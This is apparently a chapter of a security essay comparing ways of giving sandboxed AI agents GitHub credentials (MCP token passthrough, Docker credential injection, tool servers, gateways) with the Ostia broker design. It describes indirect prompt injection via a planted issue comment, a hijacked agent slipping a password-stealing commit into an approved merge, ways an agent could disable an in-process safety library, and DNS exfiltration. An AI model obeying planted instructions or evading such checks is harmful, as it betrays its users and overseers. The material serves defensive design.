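MCP does not specify who holds the authority to act. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, IBM, 2026) observes that it defines how agents communicate but not how to make execution reliable or safe. The same `tools/call` request can therefore pass through a filter or go to a broker, depending on whose token reaches GitHub.

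### Token forwarding

Suppose Ana's agent has her GitHub token and includes it in each request. A proxy relays messages between the agent and GitHub. It checks that each request is for a comment in `acme/site` before forwarding it with the same token.

Although the proxy sends the final message to GitHub, it is a filter because it adds no authority of its own. If the agent bypassed the proxy, it could send GitHub the same message with the same token, and GitHub would accept it.

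An MCP server can be in the same position. It might receive the `add_comment` call along with Ana's GitHub token, then write the API request to GitHub itself and attach that token. The server does more than a simple proxy, but the agent still has what it needs to post the comment without the server.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids this practice, which it calls token passthrough. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token whose audience, the service it was issued for, is not that server. If the server needs to contact another service, it "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". It has to use a separate token from the other service's authorisation system.

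Ana's request therefore involves two tokens. The agent uses the first, which doesn't work at GitHub, to prove to the MCP server that it may call `add_comment`. The server uses the second to post the comment, and the agent never sees that token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the rule. A client with a token that works at the other service can go there directly and avoid the server's limits and checks. The other service's logs may also show requests as coming from the wrong party, which makes incidents harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one service can use the token at the others.

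Following the rule can be difficult. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol offered no standard way for a server to authenticate itself to the service behind it, and that even official servers could not follow the advice. The rule also covers only part of what an agent might use. In the November 2025 version, authorisation is optional, and servers that communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. Such servers usually run on the user's machine. If the agent can read the same environment, it can get the token too, however the server handles it.

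A gateway in front of an MCP server can forward the agent's token without breaking the rule if the token was issued for that server. The July 2026 version of MCP makes such gateways easier to build. According to @IT, requests can carry `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, so a gateway can authorise each call before it reaches the server's code. A server can also specify arguments to be copied into headers, so the gateway doesn't have to read the rest of the message. If the server has its own GitHub token, the gateway is a filter in front of a broker.

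### Credential injection in Docker's sandbox

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in isolated environments. Its documentation, Docker's *Manage credentials*, describes a proxy on the host, the machine outside the sandbox, that adds credentials to the agent's requests. Ana can give the proxy access to her GitHub token with this command, which she runs on the host:

`sbx secret set github --command 'gh auth token'`

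Docker stores the command rather than the token. The host runs the command when the proxy needs the token and by default keeps the result for 55 minutes. Ana could instead store the token itself, normally in the operating system's protected password store. The agent then posts the comment as follows.

1. The agent runs the same `gh` command as before, this time inside the sandbox.
2. `gh` needs a token before it will send anything. It has only a placeholder, `proxy-managed`, so it writes the message to GitHub with that in the header where the token should be.
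3. The proxy intercepts the message and checks that the sandbox's network policy permits the destination.
4. It looks for a service that matches the destination. The built-in `github` service covers six domains, including `api.github.com`, where this message is going.
5. It overwrites the header with Ana's real token and forwards the message. GitHub posts the comment under her name.

Three settings control the injection: which requests match, which header to write, and what value to put in it. A "kit", which supplies an agent's settings, defines the first two, and the user provides the value. Kits that come with Docker's tool can use credentials straight away, but for any other kit the user must approve each credential and the domains that may receive it. If nobody is there to approve it, as in an automated job, the sandbox starts without the credential.

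The proxy can replace a header only if it can read the message. Ana's message uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, so the proxy must decrypt it and encrypt it again for GitHub. If a message uses unencrypted HTTP, Docker's proxy still applies the network policy, but it adds no credential from the host and leaves in place any credential the agent has included. The proxy blocks unencrypted exchanges that obtain or renew a token through OAuth, a standard for letting one program use an account at another service.

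Another exception arises when an agent signs in with OAuth and the service returns a new token. The proxy normally keeps the real token and gives the sandbox a placeholder, but a kit can set `passthrough: true` to let the real token into the sandbox. Docker warns that this reduces isolation. The setting is easy to confuse with MCP's token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. Docker's setting sends a token to the client instead, but in both cases the agent ends up with a token that works at the service.

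The same proxy can therefore filter one message and supply the authority for the next. If Ana's agent uses the placeholder over HTTPS, it depends on the proxy for access to GitHub. If the agent has a real token, because of `passthrough: true` or because someone put one in the sandbox, the proxy only controls whether the message may leave.

Docker has a separate, experimental method for services that don't fit this scheme. The user chooses the domains and headers for a secret, and the sandbox receives a random placeholder for it. Docker's proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret only in the chosen headers, and only over HTTPS. In August 2026, an earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that replaced it anywhere in a message. The current proxy also searches the service's reply for the secret and three common encodings of it, in case the service repeats it. Docker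 acknowledges that this search cannot catch every form of the secret.

### Is credential injection a filter or a broker?

Credential injection closely resembles a filtering sandbox that raises a client's privileges for one call, except that the sandbox's client still makes the call itself. With credential injection, the agent's message stops at the proxy, which sends GitHub a new message with the proxy's credential. The proxy is therefore a broker in that it supplies the authority for the request. But it forwards the rest of the message largely as the agent wrote it, so the agent still decides what to ask GitHub to do.

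How much freedom this leaves depends on what the proxy checks. Docker's `github` service matches domains, so a message that closes issue 41 would receive the same token as one that comments on it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a proxy that can also match the path of a request. One example in Loganathan (2026), *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, adds a GitHub token only to requests for `/repos/*` or `/user` at `api.github.com`. The proxy can also fetch a credential from a customer's own server when needed, such as a short-lived token for a particular user. If that server fails to respond properly, the proxy rejects the agent's request.

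haulos describes a stricter design in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*. Its proxy limits GitHub requests by path and by method (the word at the start of a request, such as `POST` or `DELETE`), and can confine them to specific repositories. A rule could allow comments in `acme/site` and nothing else. The agent would still write the request, but the proxy would send only requests of that kind.

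### Tool services

A tool service also writes the request for the agent. For example, an MCP server might run outside the agent's sandbox, hold a GitHub token that the agent cannot read, and offer the `add_comment` tool.

1. The agent's software sends the `tools/call` request with the repository, the issue number and the comment.
2. The server checks that the arguments have the right types, that the agent may use the tool and that its policy covers `acme/site`.
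3. The server writes a new message to GitHub. It chooses the method and the domain, builds the path from the repository and issue number, and adds its own token.
4. It sends the message, reads GitHub's reply and returns a result to the agent.

The agent supplies three values, and the server writes the rest of the message. The agent can't turn the comment into a deletion, because the server has no code for this tool that would write a deletion message. This is close to how Ostia handles `rename` or `mkdir`, where the broker carries out the whole operation and reports whether it succeeded.

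Ostia's broker often returned a descriptor, which the client could then use without the broker. MCP has no equivalent. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, can return an identifier called a handle, which the agent includes in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, Model Context Protocol states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. If a server doesn't authenticate callers, anyone who has the handle can use it.

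A tool service may also ask the user before it acts, a feature MCP calls elicitation. According to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that elicitation was generally available on several Claude plans, and GitHub's server already used it. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the server replies to the first call with a request for more input, and the agent's software repeats the call with the user's answer. If Ana answers "yes", the server posts the comment with its own token, whereas under command approval her "yes" would have released a command that runs with the agent's token. When the question is a form, the answer comes back through the agent's software, so the server has to rely on that software to have asked her.

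A typed argument can leave the agent a lot of freedom. The MCP specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, whose arguments are a region and a database query. The server can check that the query is text, but the agent decides what the query does, from reading one row to deleting a whole table. A tool like this is formally a tool service, but in practice it is closer to credential injection.

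### Running the whole command outside the sandbox

Many developer tools are already command-line programs, and turning each into an MCP server takes work. The small open-source project *claw-wrap*, by dedene, lets an agent keep using these programs but runs them elsewhere. It uses a stand-in program inside the sandbox and a continuously running background program, called a daemon, outside it.

Inside the sandbox, `gh` is a symbolic link to the stand-in. When Ana's agent runs `gh issue comment 41 --repo acme/site --body "The link works now."`, the command starts the stand-in.

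1. The stand-in starts instead of the real `gh`. It reads a shared secret, uses it to sign the request together with the current time, and sends the result to the daemon over a Unix domain socket.
2. The daemon verifies the signature, confirms that the request comes from the permitted user account, and rejects it if it is more than five seconds old.
3. It compares the arguments with a list of forbidden patterns. An administrator could, for example, block any command that contains `delete --force`.
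4. It fetches the GitHub token from a password store and starts the real `gh` outside the sandbox, with the token in its environment.
5. It streams the output back to the stand-in, which prints it as if `gh` had run in the sandbox.

claw-wrap is a delegating design because its daemon checks the request, runs the command and holds the token. The real `gh` runs where the agent can't interfere with it and writes the message to GitHub.

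The stand-in does the same job as Ostia's emulation library and, like the library, does not need to be trusted. An agent could bypass the stand-in, read the shared secret and sign its own requests, but the daemon would apply the same checks to them. The signature therefore proves only that the sender could read the secret, not which program sent the request.

claw-wrap and Ostia differ in what they intercept. Ostia's kernel module catches blocked system calls wherever they occur in a program. claw-wrap relies on the agent running a command by a name that leads to the stand-in. If the agent finds another copy of `gh`, it can run it, but that copy has no token.

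claw-wrap's broker also carries out much larger operations. Ostia's broker might open one file, whereas the daemon runs a complete program with all its options. The administrator chooses which programs are available, but within each one, the daemon permits any arguments that no pattern forbids. Ostia's policies work the other way and list what the client may do. The difference matters for a program such as `gh`, which has a subcommand, `gh api`, that sends almost any request the caller specifies. With that subcommand available, the agent has nearly as much freedom as it would with credential injection.

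### One product, several arrangements

By late 2026, products for running agents commonly offered more than one of these arrangements. Anthropic began adding the new MCP version to its Claude products the day it came out (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026), and Claude Code also has approval rules for shell commands. Managed agents in Google's Gemini API can use credential injection. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) shows one running `gh` with `dummy` as its token, which a proxy replaces with the real one on the way to GitHub.

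Besides its proxy, Docker has two other ways to let sandboxed agents use credentials. An MCP gateway on the host keeps the secrets for connecting to MCP servers and makes those connections on the agents' behalf. For SSH, a protocol programmers often use to upload code, Docker can connect the sandbox to a program on the host that holds the user's private keys. Processes in the sandbox can use this program to sign data, which is enough to log in to GitHub, but they cannot copy the keys.

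If Ana runs Claude Code in Docker's sandbox, her comment could reach GitHub in several ways. An approval rule might stop the `gh` command until she agrees, and Docker's proxy would then add her token. The agent could instead call a tool on an MCP server through Docker's gateway, and the server would write the message. If Ana had pasted a real GitHub token into the sandbox, the agent could write its own message and use that token, and only the network policy could block it. Docker advises users not to set API keys by hand inside a sandbox.

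## Which of delegation's advantages does a gateway keep when it runs the tool calls?

Ostia's advantages came from specific features of its design. A gateway that runs tool calls keeps each advantage only if it has an equivalent feature, which a reviewer can usually test for.

### Checking and using the same copy

Ostia's broker reads each request from a message in its own memory, so the client cannot change the request after the check. A gateway that runs as a separate process has the same protection, because the agent sends it each tool call as a message and later changes to the agent's own copy have no effect.

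The gateway can lose this advantage when it passes the call to another program, such as an MCP server. If it forwards the original message, the server parses that message again and may read different values. Suppose Ana's agent sends an `add_comment` call that contains the `repository` field twice, first with the value `acme/site` and then with `acme/payroll`. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so the gateway might approve a comment in `acme/site` that the server then posts in `acme/payroll`. The gateway can prevent this by building a new message from the values it checked and sending that instead of the original.

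A new message doesn't help if it contains a name that another program has to look up. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system for AI agents. The gateway checks the text of a path before a tool looks it up. Son acknowledges that when agents run concurrently, the file behind the path can change between the check and the lookup, and excludes such races from the attacks the design covers. An attack like the one on `report.txt` might therefore succeed, even though the agent cannot open files itself.

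Approvals can create another gap, because when an MCP server asks for Ana's approval, the agent's software repeats the call with her answer, and a hijacked agent could change the arguments. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running AI agents on the container management system Kubernetes, avoids this by holding the original call at the gateway while a person decides. It also ties the approval to a hash, a short value computed from the tool's name and arguments that changes if any of them change. The approval expires, so an agent cannot save it for later.

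A reviewer can test this by sending calls with repeated fields, paths that contain `..` or links, and arguments that change after approval. The request that reaches the service should always match the one the gateway approved.

### A merge that changes after approval

Programmers on GitHub save their work as commits, each recording a version of the project. A branch is a line of commits, and a pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. Suppose Ana's agent has fixed a bug on its own branch and opened pull request 57 in `acme/site`. The gateway lets the agent add commits to that branch without Ana's approval, but it merges the branch into the live site only after she approves.

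| Step | Event | Latest commit on the branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana reads the changes in pull request 57 and approves the merge | `3f9a` |
| 2 | The gateway records her approval | `3f9a` |
| 3 | The agent, following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, adds a commit that copies visitors' passwords | `c07e` |
| 4 | The gateway asks GitHub to merge pull request 57 | `c07e` |
| 5 | GitHub merges the branch, including the commit that Ana never saw | `c07e` |

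The gateway used the same values it checked, and the number 57 still refers to the same pull request, but that pull request now contains different code. Tying the approval to a hash of the arguments doesn't help if the arguments are only the repository and the number, because neither has changed.

GitHub's interface offers a way to close this gap. Every commit has an identifier called a SHA, which is computed from the commit's contents. AprovanLabs, in a copy of GitHub's description of the merge request, lists a field for the SHA that the latest commit on the branch must match. The gateway can therefore send `PUT /repos/acme/site/pulls/57/merge` with this content, although a real SHA is much longer:

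```json
{
  "sha": "3f9a"
}
```

At step 4, GitHub compares `3f9a` with the latest commit, `c07e`, and refuses to merge. The gateway can then show Ana the new commit and ask her again.

This field is optional, according to Rust Digger's *PullsMergeRequest*, the documentation of a software library for GitHub, so the gateway's developers have to remember to use it. The request that updates a pull request's branch has a similar field. If the caller leaves it out, GitHub uses the SHA of the current latest commit, according to Rust Digger's *PullsUpdateBranchRequest*, so the comparison cannot detect a change.

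The SHA must also be the one that Ana saw. If the gateway asked GitHub for the latest commit at step 4 and sent that SHA, GitHub would merge `c07e`. The same mistake can happen when the gateway handles an error. *SHA parameter in accept merge request API* records that GitLab, another code hosting service, added an equivalent field after a customer asked for one. McGivern, who documented the change, explains that a mismatch produces a "409 Conflict" error with the current SHA in the message. A gateway that automatically retried with that SHA would merge a commit that nobody had approved.

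Naming the expected commit serves the same purpose as Ostia's safe file lookup, because it ties the operation to the object that the gateway checked instead of to a name. Ostia's broker can hold a file open, but the gateway cannot stop a branch from changing, so it relies on GitHub to compare the branch's current commit with the expected one when merging. This is close to Watson's recommendation that the kernel code that uses an object also check it.

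A SHA is stronger than a descriptor in one way, because a commit with different contents has a different SHA, while another program can change the contents of an open file. But the field covers only the branch that GitHub is merging. Someone could still change the branch that receives the commits, and the combined code might then behave differently from what Ana expected.

To test for this race, a reviewer can approve a merge, add a commit before the gateway sends the request, and check that GitHub refuses the merge. The same test works for other operations that depend on something another user can change. If a service has no field for the expected version, the gateway can only reread the current version just before acting. This leaves less time for another user to make a change but does not prevent it, just as resolving a path twice did not protect a filtering sandbox.

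### Removing the agent's other routes

An Ostia client cannot open files or connect to the network itself, because the kernel blocks those calls. An AI agent is in the same position only if it has no credentials that work without the gateway and no other route to the services. If another route is open, an agent without credentials might still reach an internal service that trusts every computer on the company's network. It can also use any password it finds in a file.

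The gateway must at least run outside the agent's process. Son shows how easily an agent could evade a safety library that runs in the same Python program. The agent's code could leave out the line that loads the library, replace the checking function with one that does nothing, or change the result from "denied" to "allowed". These methods work even if the library has no bugs, because the agent's code has the same rights as the code that checks it.

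Son puts his gateway in the kernel. Agents run as WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in a restricted environment. They can't make ordinary system calls and can only use 18 functions that the kernel provides. The function that runs a tool directly is not among them, so an agent has to use one that consults the gateway first.

Son also listed the routes from agents to the rest of the system and tested which ones the gateway covers.

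| Type of route | Total | Gateway or its checks apply | No controlled resource involved | Not yet covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for WebAssembly agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ordinary processes | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The six uncovered calls include `fetch` and `send_msg`. Son claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the gateway covered all 123 routes, but withdrew that claim after this count. He now claims complete coverage only for the WebAssembly functions and the MCP tools. Even there, the count includes only the routes he knew about. A bug in the compiler that prepares the agents' code could open another route, and Son notes that researchers have found such bugs before.

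*Containing the Autonomous Operator* closes other routes with network rules. An agent's container can contact only the gateway, one address where the language model runs, and the service that looks up domain names. It therefore cannot contact the Kubernetes API server, through which administrators control the whole system. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for that server and use them on the agent's behalf. Any code the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, normally with no access to outside networks.

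If an agent stole a tool server's token and found a route to the API server, a further set of rules would apply there. For example, the API server would reject a request from an agent's account to reduce a service to zero running copies. The design recommends putting the same rule in both places, because the gateway has more information about the request but the API server is harder to bypass.

Two of the permitted routes can still carry data out. The agent has to send text to the language model, so the company that runs the model may receive confidential data. The example rules also let the agent look up any domain name. Unless the operator restricts these lookups too, an attacker who controls a domain could receive data that the agent encodes in the names it looks up.

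The proposal includes no measurements of how well the design resists attacks. How easily an operator can apply it depends on the cloud provider. Google's and Microsoft's Kubernetes services can restrict connections by domain name, but Amazon's built-in network rules cannot, so operators there need additional software or a proxy.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached systems by routes their operators had not meant to leave open. A reviewer can look for such routes by switching the gateway off and giving the agent its usual tasks. If the agent can still change anything outside its sandbox, it has another route. The reviewer should also search the agent's files, environment variables and running processes for credentials. Then they can put a working test token in the sandbox and try to contact the service directly from there. This shows whether the network rules would block direct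 access if a real token leaked.

### Records that the gateway does and does not control

Ostia's broker uses its own records of the client both to check a request and to carry it out. A gateway can do the same for the permissions it grants. It can record which tools an agent may use, which calls a person has approved and how many changes the agent has made today. The agent can change these records only by making calls the gateway counts.

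These records can support useful limits even when nobody is attacking the system. For example, an agent might keep restarting a service that is failing because of a faulty database. The gateway in the Kubernetes design counts repeated repairs of the same object and hands the problem to a person when the count reaches a limit.

The gateway does not control the state of a remote service. GitHub stores the contents and edit permissions of pull request 57, and other people can change both without going through the gateway, so any copy the gateway keeps can become outdated.

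*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that decides whether to allow a tool call by predicting its effect. The monitor records the current state, *s*, which could show, for example, which files contain sensitive data. A function, Δ, predicts how a call will change that state. The monitor handles each call, *t*, as follows.

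1. It suspends the call and calculates the predicted state, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*).
2. It checks *s′* against the policy.
3. If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the call, keeps *s* as its record and tells the agent what went wrong.
4. Otherwise, the tool runs and the monitor records *s′* as the new state.

This monitor is a filter, but a gateway that runs tool calls could make the same predictions.

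Some facts about the state are uncertain, so the monitor can work with probabilities. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent uses a tool to remove sensitive data from `a.txt`, combines the result with `b.txt` and tries to send the combined file to another company. There is a 90% chance that `a.txt` contains sensitive data and a 20% chance that `b.txt` does, and the tool fails 10% of the time.

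If these events are independent, the chance that the tool leaves sensitive data from `a.txt` is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the combined file contains sensitive data from either source is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the events may be related. For example, the tool might always fail on the type of data in `a.txt`. The chance that `a.txt` is sensitive and the tool fails could then be as high as the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 0.1. If this never happens when `b.txt` is sensitive, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A policy that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one only if the monitor used the worst-case figure.

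Calculating the exact worst case takes too long when there are many facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never gives a lower risk than the exact method. They tested it on sequences of tool calls from two collections of agent tasks. It blocked every sequence that the exact method would have blocked, and the exact method would also have blocked at least 98.3% of the sequences it blocked. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, the researchers generated the probabilities at random and used the same rules about tools in both methods, so the tests show that the approximation is accurate but not that the monitor correctly predicts what real tools do.

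The prediction can be wrong if the rules for a tool are wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to decide what each command does to sensitive data. This is easy for `cp`, since a copy is as sensitive as the original, but harder for `xargs`, which runs whatever command it is given. They acknowledge that agents often write new scripts as they work, and nobody can write rules for those in advance.

An attacker can also make the probabilities wrong. The researchers suggest that a security engineer estimate how often a tool fails by running it on test data, and they assume that attackers cannot make it fail more often. But someone who can choose a document's text might word it so that the tool misses the sensitive parts.

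Even with perfect rules and probabilities, the monitor's record of the state can be wrong. A colleague of Ana's might add salaries to `b.txt` after the monitor has classified it as harmless, without making a tool call that passes through the monitor. A tool might also stop halfway, and the monitor would still record the state it predicted unless it checked the result. Janus had a similar problem when its record of a socket no longer matched the kernel's.

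A reviewer can reproduce both problems by changing a resource from another account and by making a tool fail after the gateway has approved the call. The gateway should detect that its record differs from the resource's actual state before it makes its next decision. For a merge, it can send the expected SHA instead of relying on its record.

### Choosing how to carry out a request

Garfinkel and colleagues describe Ostia's broker as a proxy that turns each request into a form with a predictable result. This is possible because `open` has a few arguments with known meanings, so the broker can determine what the client is requesting and choose a safe way to do it.

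A gateway keeps this advantage when its tools perform specific operations with typed arguments. With a tool called `merge_pull_request`, it can add the expected SHA if the agent leaves it out. It can also enforce precise rules. In the Kubernetes design, one short rule blocks any call to the `k8s_scale` tool whose `replicas` argument is 0. The gateway can also replace a risky operation with a safer one, such as a tool that proposes a change as a pull request so that a person reviews it before it takes effect.

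A gateway loses most of this choice when the agent sends free-form commands. If the agent sends a shell script, the gateway has to work out what the script will do before it can change how any part of the script runs. A script can also express the same operation in many ways, so a rule that matches one form will miss others.

Son gives the example of an agent that runs this command in a folder of web pages:

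`for f in *; do mv $f .$f; done`

The command puts a dot in front of each file's name, which hides the files and changes the addresses the website depends on. Son's gateway uses a language model to classify calls as dangerous or safe, and the model allowed this one because it looked like an ordinary file rename. The model correctly classified as dangerous a command that would overwrite a whole disk with zeros.

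In a test of 101 tool calls, Son's gateway blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without its language model, it blocked only 10 of the dangerous calls. Son wrote and labelled the test himself, so the figures may not apply to other agents. The results still suggest that fixed rules miss many dangerous requests when tools accept commands or other open-ended text, and that a language model catches more of them but not all.

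A reviewer can choose one forbidden operation and try to request it in as many ways as possible. A well-designed typed tool should offer only one way to request it, and the gateway should always refuse. If the agent also has a command tool, the reviewer should repeat the test with that tool, because the agent could use it to attempt the same operation.

### How much code has to be trusted

Ostia had only about 3,400 lines of trusted code, apart from Linux itself, partly because its broker handled a limited set of system calls.

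A gateway for AI agents usually connects to many services. For each one, it needs code to build requests, interpret replies and renew credentials. A bug in the GitHub connector could let an agent change the wrong repository, even if the policy-checking code is correct. The connector is therefore part of the trusted computing base for anything its credentials allow.

The rest of the trusted computing base can also be large. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* relies on the Kubernetes control software, the kernel on each machine, the gateway, the policy engine and the service that verifies identities. Anima OS has about 286,000 lines of code, of which about 194,000 are in the kernel. We can't compare these figures directly with Ostia's, because they cover a whole operating system and Ostia's figure leaves out Linux. But Son's gateway runs inside that kernel, so a serious mistake elsewhere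 in the kernel could defeat it.

His gateway also depends on its language model, which nobody can review line by line the way they could review Ostia's policy engine. Anima OS does not check at startup that the model file is genuine, so an attacker who replaced the file could change the gateway's decisions. If the model is missing or stops working, the gateway denies every call, which prevents unchecked calls but also halts the agents.

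Developers can limit the damage from a faulty connector by running each connector separately with its own credentials. In the Kubernetes design, for example, the server that proposes code changes can only open pull requests, and a different server reads logs. This reduces how much depends on each part of the trusted code, but not the total amount of that code.

A reviewer should list every component that holds a credential, can change the policy or can alter a request after the check, rather than count only the gateway's lines of code. For each component, the reviewer can ask what an agent could do if it behaved incorrectly.

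### Checking every call instead of returning a descriptor

Ostia does not check reads and writes through a descriptor the client already has. If Ana changes the policy after the viewer has opened a file, the viewer can keep reading that file.

A gateway normally checks every tool call, so it can withdraw permission at any time. In the Kubernetes design, an operator can stop an agent by cancelling its identity, even if the agent's container keeps running, because every call to the gateway requires that identity. The gateway can also record what the agent does with a resource over time, while Ostia's broker can record only that the client opened it.

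This control takes time. Son measured 358 milliseconds per call for his gateway's default language model and 11.3 microseconds for all the other checks together. The model handles one call at a time, so all agents together can make only about 2.8 calls per second, and a busy agent can delay the others. This speed is often enough for a single AI agent, which may take several seconds to choose its next call, but not for a program that reads thousands of small pieces of a file.

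Checking each call separately can still miss a risk that builds up over several calls. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which an agent would send information from two messages to an outside service. One message has a 45% chance of being confidential and the other a 25% chance. A monitor with a 50% limit would allow both if it checked them separately. But the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%, so the monitor has to check them together.

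A descriptor also keeps referring to the same file, an advantage that tool calls usually lack. Each tool call names its object again, and the name may by then refer to something else. This is how the agent in the earlier example could get an unapproved commit merged. An identifier such as a SHA can solve the problem, but only if the service provides one.

Some tools return something that works much like a descriptor. For example, a storage service might give the agent a temporary download link. Until the link expires, anyone who has it can use it without going through the gateway. To find such access, a reviewer can revoke an agent's permissions and then try every link, token and session identifier the agent received earlier. Any that still work give access the gateway can no longer control.

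### Comparing Ostia with a gateway

| Ostia's advantage | Does a gateway keep it? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The client cannot change a request after sending it | Kept | A separate gateway has its own copy of each tool call |
| The broker uses the same values that it checked | Kept on a condition | The gateway must build the outgoing request from those values, and no other program may interpret them differently |
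| The broker acts on the same object that it checked | Kept on a condition | The service must accept a fixed identifier, such as a SHA, and refuse the request if the object has changed |
| The client has no authority of its own | Kept on a condition | The agent must have no usable credentials and no route around the gateway |
| The client cannot alter the broker's records | Kept | The gateway holds its own record of permissions, approvals and limits |
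| The broker controls most of the state that affects a request | Lost for remote services | Other people and programs can change the service's state |
| The broker chooses how to act | Kept on a condition | Tools must perform specific operations instead of running free-form commands |
| The trusted code is small | Usually lost | Connectors, policy engines and sometimes language models add to it |
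| A descriptor keeps referring to the same object | Usually lost | Most tool calls name the object again, but the gateway can check each call and withdraw permission |

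## What happens when the broker is misled, faulty or compromised?

A mistake by a broker can do more harm than the same mistake by a monitor. If an attacker tricks a monitor into approving a call, the client can still do only what its own rights allow, whereas a tricked broker supplies rights that the client never had. The broker is then a confused deputy, a program misled into using its authority for someone who is not entitled to it.

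### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The article describes events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler was in a directory called `SYSX`. It recorded which language features people used and wrote this to a file there called `STAT`, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in `SYSX`. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing information was in another `SYSX` file, called `BILL`.

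1. A user ran the compiler and named `BILL` as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence to write in `SYSX`, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which the company lost.

Hardy found no good check to add to the compiler. It could not reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not reject every file in `SYSX` either, because some users might have permission to write there. Rejecting only `BILL` would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when first written and became wrong only when the staff added the licence.

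He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the licence to write its statistics and the user's own rights to write the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one it meant to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose one of its two authorities before opening a file, but some programs soon needed more than two.

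Hardy preferred capabilities, with which the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who could not write to `BILL` would have no capability for it to give, so the compiler would not need a check.

Ostia's broker is exposed to the same trick, because it accepts path names from a client and opens files that the client cannot open. To guard against this, it checks each name against the policy and adopts the user's identity before making the call. For calls such as `bind`, the client passes a descriptor, much as Hardy recommended.

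A gateway for AI agents often has only the first defence. If it uses one company-wide token, every request to GitHub carries the company's authority, and GitHub cannot identify which employee the request is for.

### Two problems with one name

Papers on AI agents use "confused deputy" for two different problems. One is the problem Hardy described, in which a user gets access through a program that they do not have themselves. Suppose a company runs a gateway whose GitHub token covers both `acme/site` and `acme/payroll`. Ben, a contractor, may read only `acme/site`. He asks his agent to summarise the latest issue in `acme/payroll`, and the gateway fetches it with the company's token.

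Suppose an attacker comments on issue 41 in `acme/site`, telling any AI agent that reads the comment to copy the payroll files into a public issue. Ana is allowed to read those files and create public issues. She asks her agent to summarise issue 41, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

| | Ben's request | The planted comment |
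|---|---|---|
| Who misuses the authority? | The user | An outsider who wrote text that the agent read |
| May the user do this? | No | Yes |
| Did the user ask for it? | Yes | No |
| Would checking the user's permissions stop it? | Yes | No |

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give definitions that help separate the two. They describe permissions as a graph, in which a link from user A to A's calendar means that A may use it. There is no link from A to user B's calendar, so a system that checks the graph would refuse a request like Ben's. They define indirect prompt injection by two other faults: the agent follows instructions from a source that has no right to give them, and its action does not serve the user's task. A gateway can look up a permission fairly easily, but to detect the other faults it would have to know which text led the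 model to act. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this can only be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, use "confused deputy" for the planted comment. This usage is common, but Hardy described a closer match, which he called the "companion problem" to his own confused deputy problem. Anyone who runs a program lends it their authority, and a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden malicious purpose, can turn that authority against them. An agent that has read a planted comment is much like a Trojan horse, although nobody designed it to be malicious.

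### What hiding the token achieves

Credential injection prevents theft of Ana's token by keeping it out of her agent's reach. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SUDP* that when an agent holds a token, an attacker who briefly compromises the agent can copy the token and use it after the agent has stopped. They cite an audit of 17,022 add-on "skills" for AI agents that found credential leaks in 520.

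But the attacker who planted the comment doesn't need to see the token to use it. A proxy that checks only the destination will add Ana's token to the attacker's request as well as to the one she wanted. Yu and colleagues compared existing products and found that some, such as Aegis and IronClaw, kept secrets from a hijacked agent but didn't tie a user's approval to a specific operation.

Better models help, but an attacker can often try more than once. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models. In coding tasks, attackers who adapted their text succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Someone who can post comments on a public repository can easily make a hundred attempts.

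Dantuluri and Sundi examined three common frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none had built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its authority. They ran attacks only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. Their employer, VotalAI, sells a product that adds such limits.

### Approving one operation at a time

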